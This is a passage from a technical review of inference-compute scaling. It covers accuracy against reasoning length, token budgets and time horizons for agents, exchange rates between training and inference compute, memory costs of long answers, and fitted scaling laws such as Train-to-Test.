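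METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, similarly distinguishes stopping one run at several points from starting separate runs with different budgets. The two methods give comparable curves only if the agent does not plan around its budget. A person with a week to finish a project would start it differently from a person with a day, and for the same reason METR recommends telling agents their budget.

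Most available results for the newest models are single points rather than full curves of accuracy against tokens. Anthropic reports that Fable 5, even at medium effort, scored highest among frontier models on FrontierCode, a test of difficult programming tasks. This suggests that better training can replace some reasoning, but without token counts it does not show how much.

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the newer Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on the Intelligence Index at maximum effort, compared with a median of 40 for similar models. Fable 5.2 generated 275 million output tokens during the evaluation, almost four times the median, and took an average of 44 minutes per task. Its higher score reflects different training as well as more tokens, so these figures do not show how much its score rises with inference compute. More effort is not always worthwhile, and Anthropic's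 *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* directs users whose easy requests take too long to the advice on adjusting effort.

Anthropic published four charts for the preceding model, Fable 5.1. According to the website claudefa.st, they plot score against average cost per task. Prices per token differ between models, so such charts do not show which model used fewer tokens.

METR notes that OpenAI published a curve showing the probability of solving the Erdős unit distance problem at different amounts of test-time compute. The problem concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Because the curve covers only one problem, differences in difficulty between questions cannot affect it, but its slope may not apply to any other problem.

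### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Longer reasoning can also make a model less accurate. Gema, Hägele and colleagues created tasks on which this happens in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). In one task, the model has to count the fruits when someone has an apple and an orange. The prompt also includes up to five irrelevant mathematical statements or pieces of code, but the answer is always two.

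The experiments varied the length of reasoning in two ways. The controlled experiments varied the requested amount of reasoning, either with effort settings or with phrases such as "think harder" and a token limit. The natural experiments used prompts that did not mention length, drew five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. Only the controlled experiments changed length directly, and even there the models followed the requested budgets only loosely.

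In the controlled experiments, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% with mathematical distractors and to about 80% with code distractors. OpenAI's o3 stayed stable with mathematical distractors and improved with longer reasoning when the distractors were code. DeepSeek R1 had the largest drop, from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest with five mathematical distractors, but only in the natural experiment. Distraction may have made R1's answers both longer and wrong, so its drop is weaker evidence than Opus 4's smaller ones.

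The two methods' results differed even more on zebra puzzles, in which the model combines many clues to work out who owns what. o3-mini became more accurate at higher effort settings, but when it answered the same puzzle several times, its longer answers were less accurate. The first result is the relevant one for a user deciding whether to raise the effort setting.

In 2025, Zhiyuan Zeng and colleagues reported the same pattern in natural answers. They found that correct answers from several open reasoning models were often shorter than incorrect answers to the same question. This suggests that length could help a system choose among several answers, but not that cutting the longer answers short would have made them correct.

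Length itself could also cause errors. If each step has a 1% chance of introducing a mistake that the model never corrects, a 50-step answer avoids such mistakes 61% of the time, but a 200-step answer only 13%. However, breaking a problem into more steps makes each one easier, so accuracy may rise with length before it falls. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) cites work that found this pattern and attributed the decline partly to accumulating errors. In its own experiments, more reasoning did not reliably help on questions that depend on knowing facts, and sometimes hurt. More reasoning lets a model check a calculation by redoing it, but gives it no similar way to recover a fact it never learned.

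Several results suggest that these declines depend on the task and on the model's training. Gema and colleagues found no decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K, so they had to create new tasks. In another of their tasks, predicting students' grades, some models relied more on plausible but misleading information the longer they reasoned. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt largely corrected this.

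Different training can remove a decline too. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) tested models that answer questions about sound. Without reasoning training, accuracy collapsed as the reasoning got longer, and standard reinforcement learning gave erratic results. Training that rewarded the quality of the reasoning process produced a steady rise to 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, with chains of thought of only 35 to 40 tokens. Reasoning on AIME is far longer, so the experiment does not show that the same training would prevent a decline at thousands of tokens.

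### Token budgets for agents

An agent works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, running code and correcting errors. Its budget is usually the total number of tokens in the run. That total includes the text the model reads at each step, so it can be far larger than the amount the model writes. An agent that reads 100,000 tokens at every step reads 10 million in 100 steps. During Artificial Analysis's evaluation, Fable 5.2 processed 28.3 billion input tokens, about 100 for every token it wrote. Systems can store and reuse much of the computation for text the model has already read, so total tokens do not convert directly into FLOP.

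McFadyen and colleagues, whose comparison of one long attempt with several shorter ones came up earlier, also measured what happens when a run gets a larger budget. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. When the text grew too long, the model replaced the earlier parts with a summary and continued. It could also submit new answers after its first one. McFadyen and colleagues measured the average gain for six models between the largest budget in common use and the largest they tested. Dividing by the size of the increase on a logarithmic scale makes the benchmarks easier to compare:

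| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

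TerminalBench scores rose little, but the test increased the budget by only 37%. The rate of improvement was close to FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. By contrast, HealthBench scores rose by only 0.3 points with 625 times as many tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, but it measures that gain from a budget of 1 million tokens, well below the usual maximum budgets in the table.

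It is hard to tell exactly where a curve levels off. McFadyen and colleagues counted growth as weak if the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points, equivalent to 1 point per tenfold increase. On the 12 FrontierMath problems, each model made five runs per problem under each condition, or 60 runs in total, so one more success added 1.7 points. A single late success could therefore make a flat curve count as rising.

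These curves also cannot show harm from longer runs, because each run is scored on its best answer so far, even if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates were lower on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. There was no drop on SWE-Bench Pro.

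Some of the gains depended on telling the model whether each submission was correct, which happened in half of the runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting more answers added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, where the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points, possibly because an agent can already learn a lot by running the code. A user who does not know the right answer could not provide this feedback.

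Newer models solved harder tasks and were more consistent on most benchmarks. On tasks they could solve, they used fewer tokens on four of six benchmarks, with no clear reduction on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. The two oldest models also levelled off earliest on FrontierMath. Progress between generations therefore came more from solving new tasks than from using less inference compute on the same tasks.

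### Long tasks and time horizons

Cyber tasks provide the clearest evidence that agents can keep benefiting from very large token budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, success rose roughly log-linearly with the budget, up to 50 million tokens. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI cautions that results from METR suggest this trend may not hold for all software engineering tasks.

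One reason for the steady rise may be that longer tasks need more steps. For 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled human would need with the smallest number of tokens any agent had used to succeed. This token count grew as a power of the human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a human ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI also gives a rough guide of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for a one-hour task, which is a much steeper increase than the fitted exponents imply.

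A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's simulated cyberattack The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Token limits also affect estimates of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human time, at which it has a given chance of success. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's 80% horizon on cyber tasks from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and that of the best models from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since AISI says the longest task in the suite is 12 hours.

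With 20 times the budget, the horizons became only six or seven times as long. The fitted exponents imply that they would have become at least 20 times as long if tokens were the only obstacle, which suggests that the agents failed many of the longer tasks for other reasons. For models released over the past year, AISI also found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, a difference that would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

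Some software projects need even larger budgets. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with METR, agents have to recreate an entire program without seeing its source code. The current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 recreated gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours and passed all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The models may have seen some of the original programs during training, although Epoch found successes on programs that passed its memorisation check. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, 56%, when the benchmark was released in June.

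Performance within a single run often levels off. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found plateaus for models from every release period it examined. The blogger joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, also finds that one attempt usually levels off on a logarithmic time axis, and argues that more attempts of shorter length can perform as well. When results can be checked reliably, starting again may therefore be better than extending one run.

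Open-ended optimisation also shows diminishing returns. METR (2026) had agents try to train NanoGPT faster, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. METR estimated that each 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour, and then estimated the budget at which an agent and a human would make equal progress. After more than $10,000 of spending, the agents' break-even budgets ranged from zero to about $3,000. At METR's human rate, $3,000 buys an improvement of about 1.2%, and beyond that budget human labour would have achieved more for the same money.

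GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but the apparent improvements from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested their final programs. Training times vary randomly, so an agent that keeps its best measurement can seem to make progress by luck alone. In most runs, experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost, so these curves mainly measure the returns to running more experiments and, to a much smaller extent, the returns to using more reasoning tokens.

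## Exchange rates between training and inference at equal accuracy

Most of the curves so far follow one trained model as its inference compute grows. Measuring an exchange rate requires at least two models with different amounts of training, tested at enough inference budgets to show where they reach the same score. This takes the least compute with small networks, and the first such measurements used a board game.

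### Training and search in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks of different sizes to play Hex using AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game by playing against itself. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins.

AlphaZero's inference compute is easy to vary. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations, and the network evaluates every position in the tree. A larger tree takes more compute and usually leads to a better move. Jones used trees of 64 positions during training, then tested saved networks on a 9×9 board with trees of 1 to 512 positions. Jones then looked for the smallest combinations of training and test-time compute that reached each level of playing strength.

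Combinations of training and test-time compute that give the same strength lie along straight lines on logarithmic axes. A tenfold increase in training compute reduced the test-time compute needed for the same strength by a factor of about 15. This tradeoff ends when the search tree contains only one position, because there is no search left to remove. In the notation used earlier for the accuracy surface, the ratio α/β is log₁₀ 15, or about 1.18.

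Jones had expected test-time compute to improve performance much less than the same amount of training compute, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

The exchange rate relates proportional changes in training and inference compute, so a developer can't use it alone to determine whether a trade reduces total compute. Jones's largest networks had 8 layers of 1,024 neurons, or about 8 million weights, so a search of 64 positions takes roughly 10⁹ FLOP. Training runs went up to about 10¹⁷ FLOP. Increasing training from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP adds 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and saves at most 10⁹ FLOP per move, so the program would have to play at least about 90 million moves before the inference savings matched the extra training compute.

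Hex is also a favourable case for search because the program can use the exact rules to simulate any line of play. A language model answering a science question has no such simulator.

### How far each technique can stretch the trade

In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) compared several techniques, including the tree search that AlphaZero uses. For each technique, they estimated the span of the trade, which is how far training and inference compute can move in opposite directions while performance stays constant. They counted only the region where the marginal exchange rate was better than 6 to 1, so further trading may be possible beyond the listed span at a worse rate.

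Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reprints the figures in orders of magnitude. The table below converts them to factors, and the last column gives the average change in inference compute for each tenfold change in training compute.

| Technique | Span in training | Span in inference | Inference factor per tenfold of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining a smaller model | 16 times | 5 times | 3.8 |
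| Tree search in games | 40 times | 40 times | 10 |
| Pruning (removing weights from a network) | about 10 times | about 10 times | about 10 |
| Repeated sampling, expensive verification | 10 times | 28 times | 28 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap verification | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | 100 |

Villalobos and Atkinson gave no span for chain of thought. Their report predates reasoning models, and at the time people either used chain of thought or did not, so there was no range to measure.

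Repeated sampling with low-compute verification can replace training compute over by far the widest range, but it also requires the most inference compute in exchange. Each tenfold cut in training compute requires a hundredfold increase in inference compute. The range is so wide because a proof checker or a good test suite can identify a correct answer however rare it is. With a million attempts, a model has an even chance of solving a question that it gets right only once in 1.4 million tries. Accuracy with voting or reward models, by contrast, stops improving long before a million samples.

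Villalobos and Atkinson expected few economically important tasks to combine cheap verification with harmless failures. They mentioned hacking and chip design as possible exceptions.

The spans can also change with scale. The span for tree search falls abruptly towards zero as a system approaches perfect play, while the span for sampling grows with model size when outputs take little compute to verify.

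Overtraining and tree search work by different mechanisms, so combining them can save more compute than either does alone. Overtraining and pruning both reduce the number of parameters, so using one leaves less for the other to save. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that combinations could usually save two to three orders of magnitude. Their rule of thumb for a single technique was that saving about one order of magnitude of either training or inference compute takes somewhat more than one extra order of magnitude of the other. That is close to Jones's rate. MIRI's figures for released models on GPQA Diamond imply a similar rate, with 14 times as many tokens for each tenfold cut in training compute.

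### Matching a model 14 times larger

An exchange rate for a single question leaves out how many questions the model will answer. Snell and colleagues included this by holding total compute fixed and comparing a larger model used in the ordinary way with a smaller model that uses the compute saved on training for extra inference.

Suppose the smaller model has N parameters and the larger one has M times as many. Both train on D tokens. Over its lifetime, the larger model generates T tokens, giving one answer to each question. Its total compute is

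M × (6ND + 2NT)

The smaller model needs 6ND for training. If it answers the same questions and can multiply its tokens by a factor k, its total is

6ND + k × 2NT

Setting the totals equal and solving for k gives

k = M + 3(M − 1)/R, where R = T/D

The first term is M because each token from the smaller model takes 1/M as much compute. The second term is the compute saved in training, spread over the tokens generated at inference. It contains a 3 because a training token takes three times as much compute as a generated one.

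R is the ratio of inference tokens to pretraining tokens, and it has a large effect. The table shows k for M = 14 at the three values of R that Snell and colleagues chose, with 10 trillion pretraining tokens as an example:

| R | Tokens the larger model generates in its lifetime | Times more inference for the smaller model (k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 1.6 trillion | 258 |
| 0.79 | 7.9 trillion | 63 |
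| 22 | 220 trillion | 16 |

If a model will answer only a few questions, the compute saved in training allows a lot of extra inference compute for each one. This extra compute per question shrinks toward zero as the number of questions grows.

Snell and colleagues compared the two options on MATH. The smaller model was PaLM 2-S*, and the larger one had about 14 times as many parameters. They reported results separately for five difficulty bins. On the easier questions, the smaller model with extra inference generally did better, and on the easiest it kept this advantage even at R = 22. On the hard questions, the larger model was usually better, especially at high R. In the fourth bin, which model did better depended on R and on whether the smaller model used revisions or search.

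The exchange rate within the benchmark varies with question difficulty. On easy questions, 16 times as many tokens were enough to make up for using a model 14 times smaller, but even 258 times as many could still be too few on the hardest questions.

Several choices in the comparison favour the smaller model. The larger model gives a single answer, choosing the most likely token at each step, with no voting, search or revision. It would probably improve with some extra inference compute too, but the comparison uses only the starting point of its curve, while the smaller model's inference is well tuned. The smaller model's method was also chosen using difficulty bins based on the answer key. The totals leave out the compute used to sort questions into those bins, which was about eight times the largest inference budget in the table.

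The way Snell and colleagues scaled up the larger model also matters. They increased its parameters 14-fold and kept the training data fixed. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with 14 times the compute would increase both parameters and data by about √14, or 3.7 times. That model would use the same training compute but only 3.7 times as much per generated token, so the smaller model's budget becomes

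k = √M + 3(M − 1)/R

This lowers k only from 258 to 247 at R = 0.16, but from 16 to 5.5 at R = 22. A larger model scaled in this way would therefore be much harder to match under heavy use. Snell and colleagues left this case to future work, and the 2026 law in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* lets parameters, data and samples all vary.

### Small and large models at equal inference compute

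As R grows, k approaches M, and the compute saved in training no longer matters. The comparison is then between a small and a large model with the same inference compute per question, which is what matters to someone choosing among models that others have already trained.

Brown and colleagues compared the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models at equal inference compute. They measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one sampled answer solves. On GSM8K, MATH and formal proofs, the smaller model had higher coverage at every budget they could compare. On CodeContests, the larger model was almost always better.

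These figures measure coverage, so the smaller model's advantage might disappear on GSM8K and MATH, which have no proof checker, once a system has to choose an answer. Where the advantage holds, the 8-billion-parameter model reaches the same coverage with about a ninth of the training compute and no more inference compute, so there is no tradeoff between the two.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, measured the accuracy of selected answers instead. They fine-tuned Pythia models of several sizes for mathematics and tested them on GSM8K, using a vote weighted by a reward model's scores. At small budgets, many samples from a small model worked best. The small models then levelled off, and larger ones overtook them. A fit to the best model size at each budget gave

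log₁₀ C = 1.19 × log₁₀ N + 2.03

where C is the inference compute per question in FLOP and N is the number of parameters. The best size is about 460 million parameters at 2.2 × 10¹² FLOP and 2.7 billion at 1.8 × 10¹³. Solving for N shows that it grows as C to the power 0.84. With ten times the compute, the best model is about 6.9 times larger, which leaves enough for only 1.4 times as many tokens. Most of a larger budget should therefore go to a larger model, at least for this family, task and method.

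Although the accuracy of small models eventually levels off, Wu and colleagues emphasise their value because they expect most real compute budgets to fall below that point. In their tests with Llemma, a family of mathematics models, the 7-billion-parameter version reached similar accuracy to the 34-billion one with about half the FLOP. The smaller model kept its lead until it had used about 128 samples.

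The choice of method made a bigger difference than the choice of size. Wu and colleagues introduced a tree search called REBASE, in which a reward model scores unfinished solutions and the system continues the better ones more often. All of the results below use a weighted vote on MATH-500, the 500-question subset of MATH:

| Model and method | Samples | FLOP per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
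| Llemma-7B, independent samples | 256 | 10.0 × 10¹⁴ | 45.5% |
| Llemma-7B, REBASE | 32 | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 46.8% |
| Llemma-34B, independent samples | 64 | 12.1 × 10¹⁴ | 46.7% |
| Llemma-34B, REBASE | 32 | 7.1 × 10¹⁴ | 49.2% |

With REBASE, the 7-billion-parameter model matched the accuracy the larger model reached with independent samples, using an eighth of the compute. When the larger model also used REBASE, it scored 2.4 points higher.

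### The compute used by the verifier

Every result in that table also depends on a reward model with 34 billion parameters, but the FLOP figures appear to leave out its compute. At 2 × 7 billion FLOP per token, generating 256 solutions of about 280 tokens each accounts for all of the 10.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOP listed for the 7-billion-parameter model.

If the reward model's compute is included and it reads every token once, each token takes 7 + 34 = 41 units of compute with the smaller generator and 34 + 34 = 68 with the larger one. The smaller generator's advantage per token falls from almost fivefold to 1.7-fold. It would then need nearly 1.5 times as much compute as the larger one to reach the same accuracy, instead of half as much. The saving from REBASE shrinks from eightfold to about threefold.

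The same problem affects a much larger claimed difference in size. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, compared small models that used search and reward models with single answers from the largest Llama 3.1:

| Model | Inference method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | One answer | 71.4% | 23.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Compute-optimal scaling | 66.2% | 16.7% |
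| Llama 3.2 1B | Compute-optimal scaling, budget of 512 | 72.2% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Compute-optimal scaling | 75.6% | 30.0% |

The 1-billion-parameter model beat the 405-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 by four questions out of 500. On AIME, it solved three of the 30 problems, while the larger model solved seven. Increasing the 1-billion-parameter model's budget to 512 lowered its AIME score from five problems to three. The drop could be chance, or the reward model may have picked more wrong answers from the larger pool. The 3-billion-parameter model beat the 405-billion-parameter model on both benchmarks, though only by two problems on AIME.

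Liu and colleagues list 3.07 × 10¹⁷ FLOP of inference for the 3-billion-parameter model and 4.25 × 10¹⁷ for the 405-billion-parameter one. They do not list any for the reward models they tested, which had between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model that read each generated token once would add about 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The small model's total would then be 2.4 times the large model's, rather than 28% lower.

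They also report that small models can reduce total compute, including pretraining, by a factor of 100 to 1,000. This figure holds for the experiment, but it counts all of the pretraining compute and only enough inference to run a benchmark. In Snell and colleagues' terms, R is close to zero, which is the most favourable case for a small model.

Training compute is even harder to count for distilled models, which learn from a larger model's answers. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3% on AIME with search, compared with 79.8% for a single answer from R1. Liu and colleagues list 7.56 × 10²³ FLOP of pretraining for the small model and 5.96 × 10²⁵ for R1. But the small model learned from 800,000 reasoning examples generated by R1, which had to be trained first. The lower figure is reasonable for a developer who can use an existing larger model, but it is far too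 low as an estimate of the training compute needed to reach this accuracy.

Large models also gain from search, but less than small ones do. On MATH-500, search raised the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 31.6% to 76.4% and the 72-billion one from 83.8% to 91.8%. The models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters all finished within 1.2 points of each other, so with search, a model ten times larger had almost no advantage. On AIME, which is harder, Liu and colleagues found more modest improvements, even though coverage rose a lot.

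The reward model also had to suit the generator. With some reward models, search did worse than a majority vote, partly because those reward models had been trained on a different model's answers. An exchange rate measured with one reward model may therefore not hold with another.

### Memory and long answers

FLOP can also be a poor measure of the resources inference uses. A chip has to fetch data from memory before it can calculate with it, and when generating long answers it often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier work overestimated the effectiveness of small models because it counted only FLOP.

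Most of the memory traffic comes from attention. To avoid repeating work, a model keeps a key-value cache, which stores a set of numbers for every token the model has read or written. It reads this cache again for each new token. Doubling the length of an answer doubles both the number of tokens and the average amount of cache the model reads for each one, so the total reading increases fourfold.

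For a short prompt and a long answer, the cost formula in *Kinetics* reduces to

cost ≈ 2PL + (r + I) × D × L²

where P is the number of parameters, L is the answer's length in tokens, and D is the size of the cache per token. The constant r depends on the design of the attention layers. I is the amount of calculation a chip can do in the time it takes to fetch a unit of data, and on modern chips it is large. The formula leaves out the time needed to fetch the parameters themselves, because a server handling many requests at once can fetch them once for the whole batch.

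Small models have large caches for their size. Qwen3-0.6B needs 3.5 gigabytes to cache 32,000 tokens, but only 1.2 gigabytes to store its parameters. Qwen3-32B has over 50 times as many parameters, but needs 8 gigabytes for a cache of the same length. Across the Qwen3 family, doubling the parameters increases the cache by a factor of only 1.18.

As a result, a small model can generate far fewer extra tokens on the same inference budget than its parameter count suggests. Counting only FLOPs, Sadhukhan and colleagues treat 8,000 tokens from a 14-billion-parameter model as equivalent to 24,000 from a 4-billion-parameter one. When the L² term dominates, the number of tokens the smaller model can generate depends on the square root of the ratio between the models' cache sizes per token. The larger model's cache per token is about 1.35 times as big, so the smaller model can generate only about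 1.16 times as many tokens, or about 9,000.

"Kinetics: Rethinking Test-Time Scaling Laws" tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on AIME and on programming problems. When only FLOP were counted, each model size was the best choice for some range of budgets. When memory access was also counted, the 14-billion-parameter model beat the 4-billion and 8-billion ones on AIME even at accuracies below 40%. Below 14 billion parameters, switching to a larger model was better than generating longer answers or drawing more samples. Above that size, longer reasoning became worthwhile. Choosing models with memory access taken into account reduced the resources needed for a given accuracy by up to a factor of three on NVIDIA's B200 chips.

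The threshold of 14 billion parameters applies only to these models and this way of running them. For models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it was 7 billion. Small models become more attractive again on a personal computer that handles one request at a time, because the chip must fetch all the parameters for each token. Sparse attention, in which each new token uses only part of the cache, also made small models competitive again. One practical version matched the accuracy of ordinary attention with about a ninth of the resources.

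The objection is strongest for long chains of thought. The ratio of attention compute to parameter compute grows in proportion to the length of the answer, so attention matters much less for Wu and colleagues' solutions of about 280 tokens than for 10,000 tokens of reasoning. The compute formula also covers only inference. A developer who moves from a 4-billion to a 14-billion-parameter model must also train the larger model or use one that someone else has trained.

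### Dividing a total budget

A developer who knows the exchange rate can work out how to divide compute between training and inference. Epoch AI derived a simple rule for this. Suppose that cutting training compute by β orders of magnitude and raising inference compute by α orders of magnitude leaves performance unchanged. The smallest total then has

training share = α/(α + β)

inference share = β/(α + β)

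The proof takes only a few lines. Let T be training compute and I be the total inference compute over all the questions the model will answer. Moving along the iso-accuracy curve by a step t changes the total to

T × 10^(−βt) + I × 10^(αt)

If T and I minimize the total, the derivative of the total with respect to t is zero at t = 0. Dividing that derivative by ln 10 gives αI − βT = 0, so T/I = α/β. Training therefore accounts for α/(α + β) of the total and inference for β/(α + β).

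In Epoch AI's example, α is 2 and β is 1, so offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute requires a hundredfold increase in inference compute. If a developer splits 300 zettaFLOP (3 × 10²³ FLOP) equally between the two, raising training compute by 0.1 orders of magnitude, from 150 to 189 zettaFLOP, allows a cut in inference compute of 0.2 orders of magnitude, from 150 to 95. Performance stays the same and the total falls to 283 zettaFLOP. From the recommended split of 200 for training and 100 for inference, the same step raises the total from 300 to 315 zettaFLOP.

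The best split is not very sensitive to the exchange rate. Jones's rate gives a training share of 54%. The average rates from Villalobos and Atkinson's table give shares from 37% for overtraining to 67% for repeated sampling when verification takes little compute. One kind of compute would exceed the other tenfold only if α/β were above 10 or below 0.1, far outside the range of these estimates.

Epoch AI used the rule to explain why training a leading model seemed to take about as much compute as a year of OpenAI's inference. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers at the time trained leading models on roughly 10 trillion tokens, which took as much compute as generating about 30 trillion. The comparison is only a rough check of the rule, because it assumes that all the generated tokens came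 from a model of the same size as the one in training.

The rule applies to I, the inference compute for all questions combined, rather than to the compute for a single answer, so the number of questions affects how much compute each answer should get. Suppose α and β are equal, a developer uses 10 units of compute for training and 10 for inference, and the number of questions then rises a hundredfold. If the developer changes nothing, inference will take 1,000 units and the total will be 1,010. If the developer instead trains with 100 units and uses a tenth as much inference compute per question, performance stays the same and the total is 200.

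The rule fails when no more compute can be traded between training and inference. The exchange rate has to hold only near the developer's current position, but most of the spans in the table cover just one or two orders of magnitude. A heavily used model may already be as small and overtrained as it can usefully be, with most of its compute still going to inference. Jones's single-position search is an example of this limit. In the other direction, no amount of inference compute makes up for too little training when the model cannot solve a question at all, so a developer who needs those answers has to put more compute into training regardless of the rule.

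Minimising FLOP does not necessarily minimise cost. Inference may use memory less efficiently than training, as *Kinetics* shows for long answers. Chips get cheaper over time, which favours inference because it happens later. A developer also has to choose the training budget before knowing how many people will use the model. If demand is 100 times higher than expected, the split that was best for the original forecast will have left the model undertrained.

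## Fitted laws that take both budgets as inputs

An exchange rate describes the accuracy surface near one point. A developer who wants to choose a model's size, training data and number of samples before training needs a formula for the whole surface. Most attempts start from the Chinchilla formula for loss, L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ, which already accounts for model size N and training data D.

### Lifetime inference as a cost

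In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Nikhil Sardana and colleagues kept this formula and changed what the developer minimises. The Chinchilla rule fixes training compute and looks for the lowest loss. Sardana and colleagues fix the loss and look for the smallest total of training and inference compute:

6 × N × D + 2 × N × D_inf

D_inf is the number of tokens the model will process over its whole working life, including prompts and answers. At the minimum,

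αA/Nᵅ = (1 + D_inf/3D) × βB/Dᵝ

The left side is the rate at which the loss falls as the model grows proportionally, and βB/Dᵝ is the corresponding rate for data. Without inference, the two rates are equal, which is the Chinchilla rule. If the model will process three times as many tokens at inference as in training, the bracket equals 2. The optimal model is then smaller, and 1% more parameters would reduce its loss twice as much as 1% more data. The equation has no closed-form solution, so the team solved it numerically.

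The compute saved depends on how much the model will be used. A developer who wants the quality of a Chinchilla-optimal model with 13 billion parameters, and expects 2 trillion tokens of use, saves 17% of total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer. For the quality of a Chinchilla-optimal 7-billion-parameter model and only 100 billion tokens of use, the best choice is only slightly different, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 1.18 times as much data.

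In this law, inference adds to total compute but does not affect accuracy, which depends only on N and D. Each question gets one answer of whatever length users need, so the law cannot describe a model that improves with more samples or longer reasoning.

The law also requires a forecast of lifetime demand, and Bian, Yu and colleagues (2025) consider this impractical in *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture*. They instead add the model's internal proportions to the Chinchilla formula, because two models with equal N can run at different speeds. Using more than 200 training runs, they found designs that produced up to 42% more tokens per second than Llama 3.2, with slightly higher accuracy for the same training budget. Each token therefore takes less hardware time, but accuracy in their formula still does not rise with the number of tokens generated.

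The Chinchilla formula was fitted to data that rarely went above 100 tokens per parameter, so applying it to heavily overtrained models means extrapolating. To test it there, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, the smallest of them on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling, but more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary ratios predicts. A fit to only the runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter implies that going from 10 billion to 1 trillion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.59, while a fit to all the runs implies about 0.37. A law that is used to recommend extreme overtraining therefore needs to be fitted to data from overtrained models, or it will probably overestimate the benefit.

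### Train-to-Test scaling

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, by Nicholas Roberts and colleagues (2026), adds the benefit of inference to the formula. Its Train-to-Test laws predict coverage from the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the number of samples k, subject to two limits:

6 × N × D ≤ training budget

2 × N × k ≤ inference budget

The inference budget is compute per token of output, so it does not depend on the length of the answer. Using the whole budget allows k = budget/(2N) samples from a model of size N, so halving the model's size doubles the number of samples. Because the training and inference budgets are separate limits, the laws do not determine how to divide one total between them.

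The first law adds a term to the Chinchilla formula:

−log(pass@k) ≈ E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + G/kᵞ

The left side is an average over the questions in a benchmark. With one sample (k = 1), the last term is the constant G, and the formula has the same form as Chinchilla's. As k grows, the last term shrinks as a power of k, the same pattern that earlier work on repeated sampling found.

Substituting both limits into the formula and minimising over N gives a condition much like the one for lifetime cost:

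αA/Nᵅ = βB/Dᵝ + γG/kᵞ

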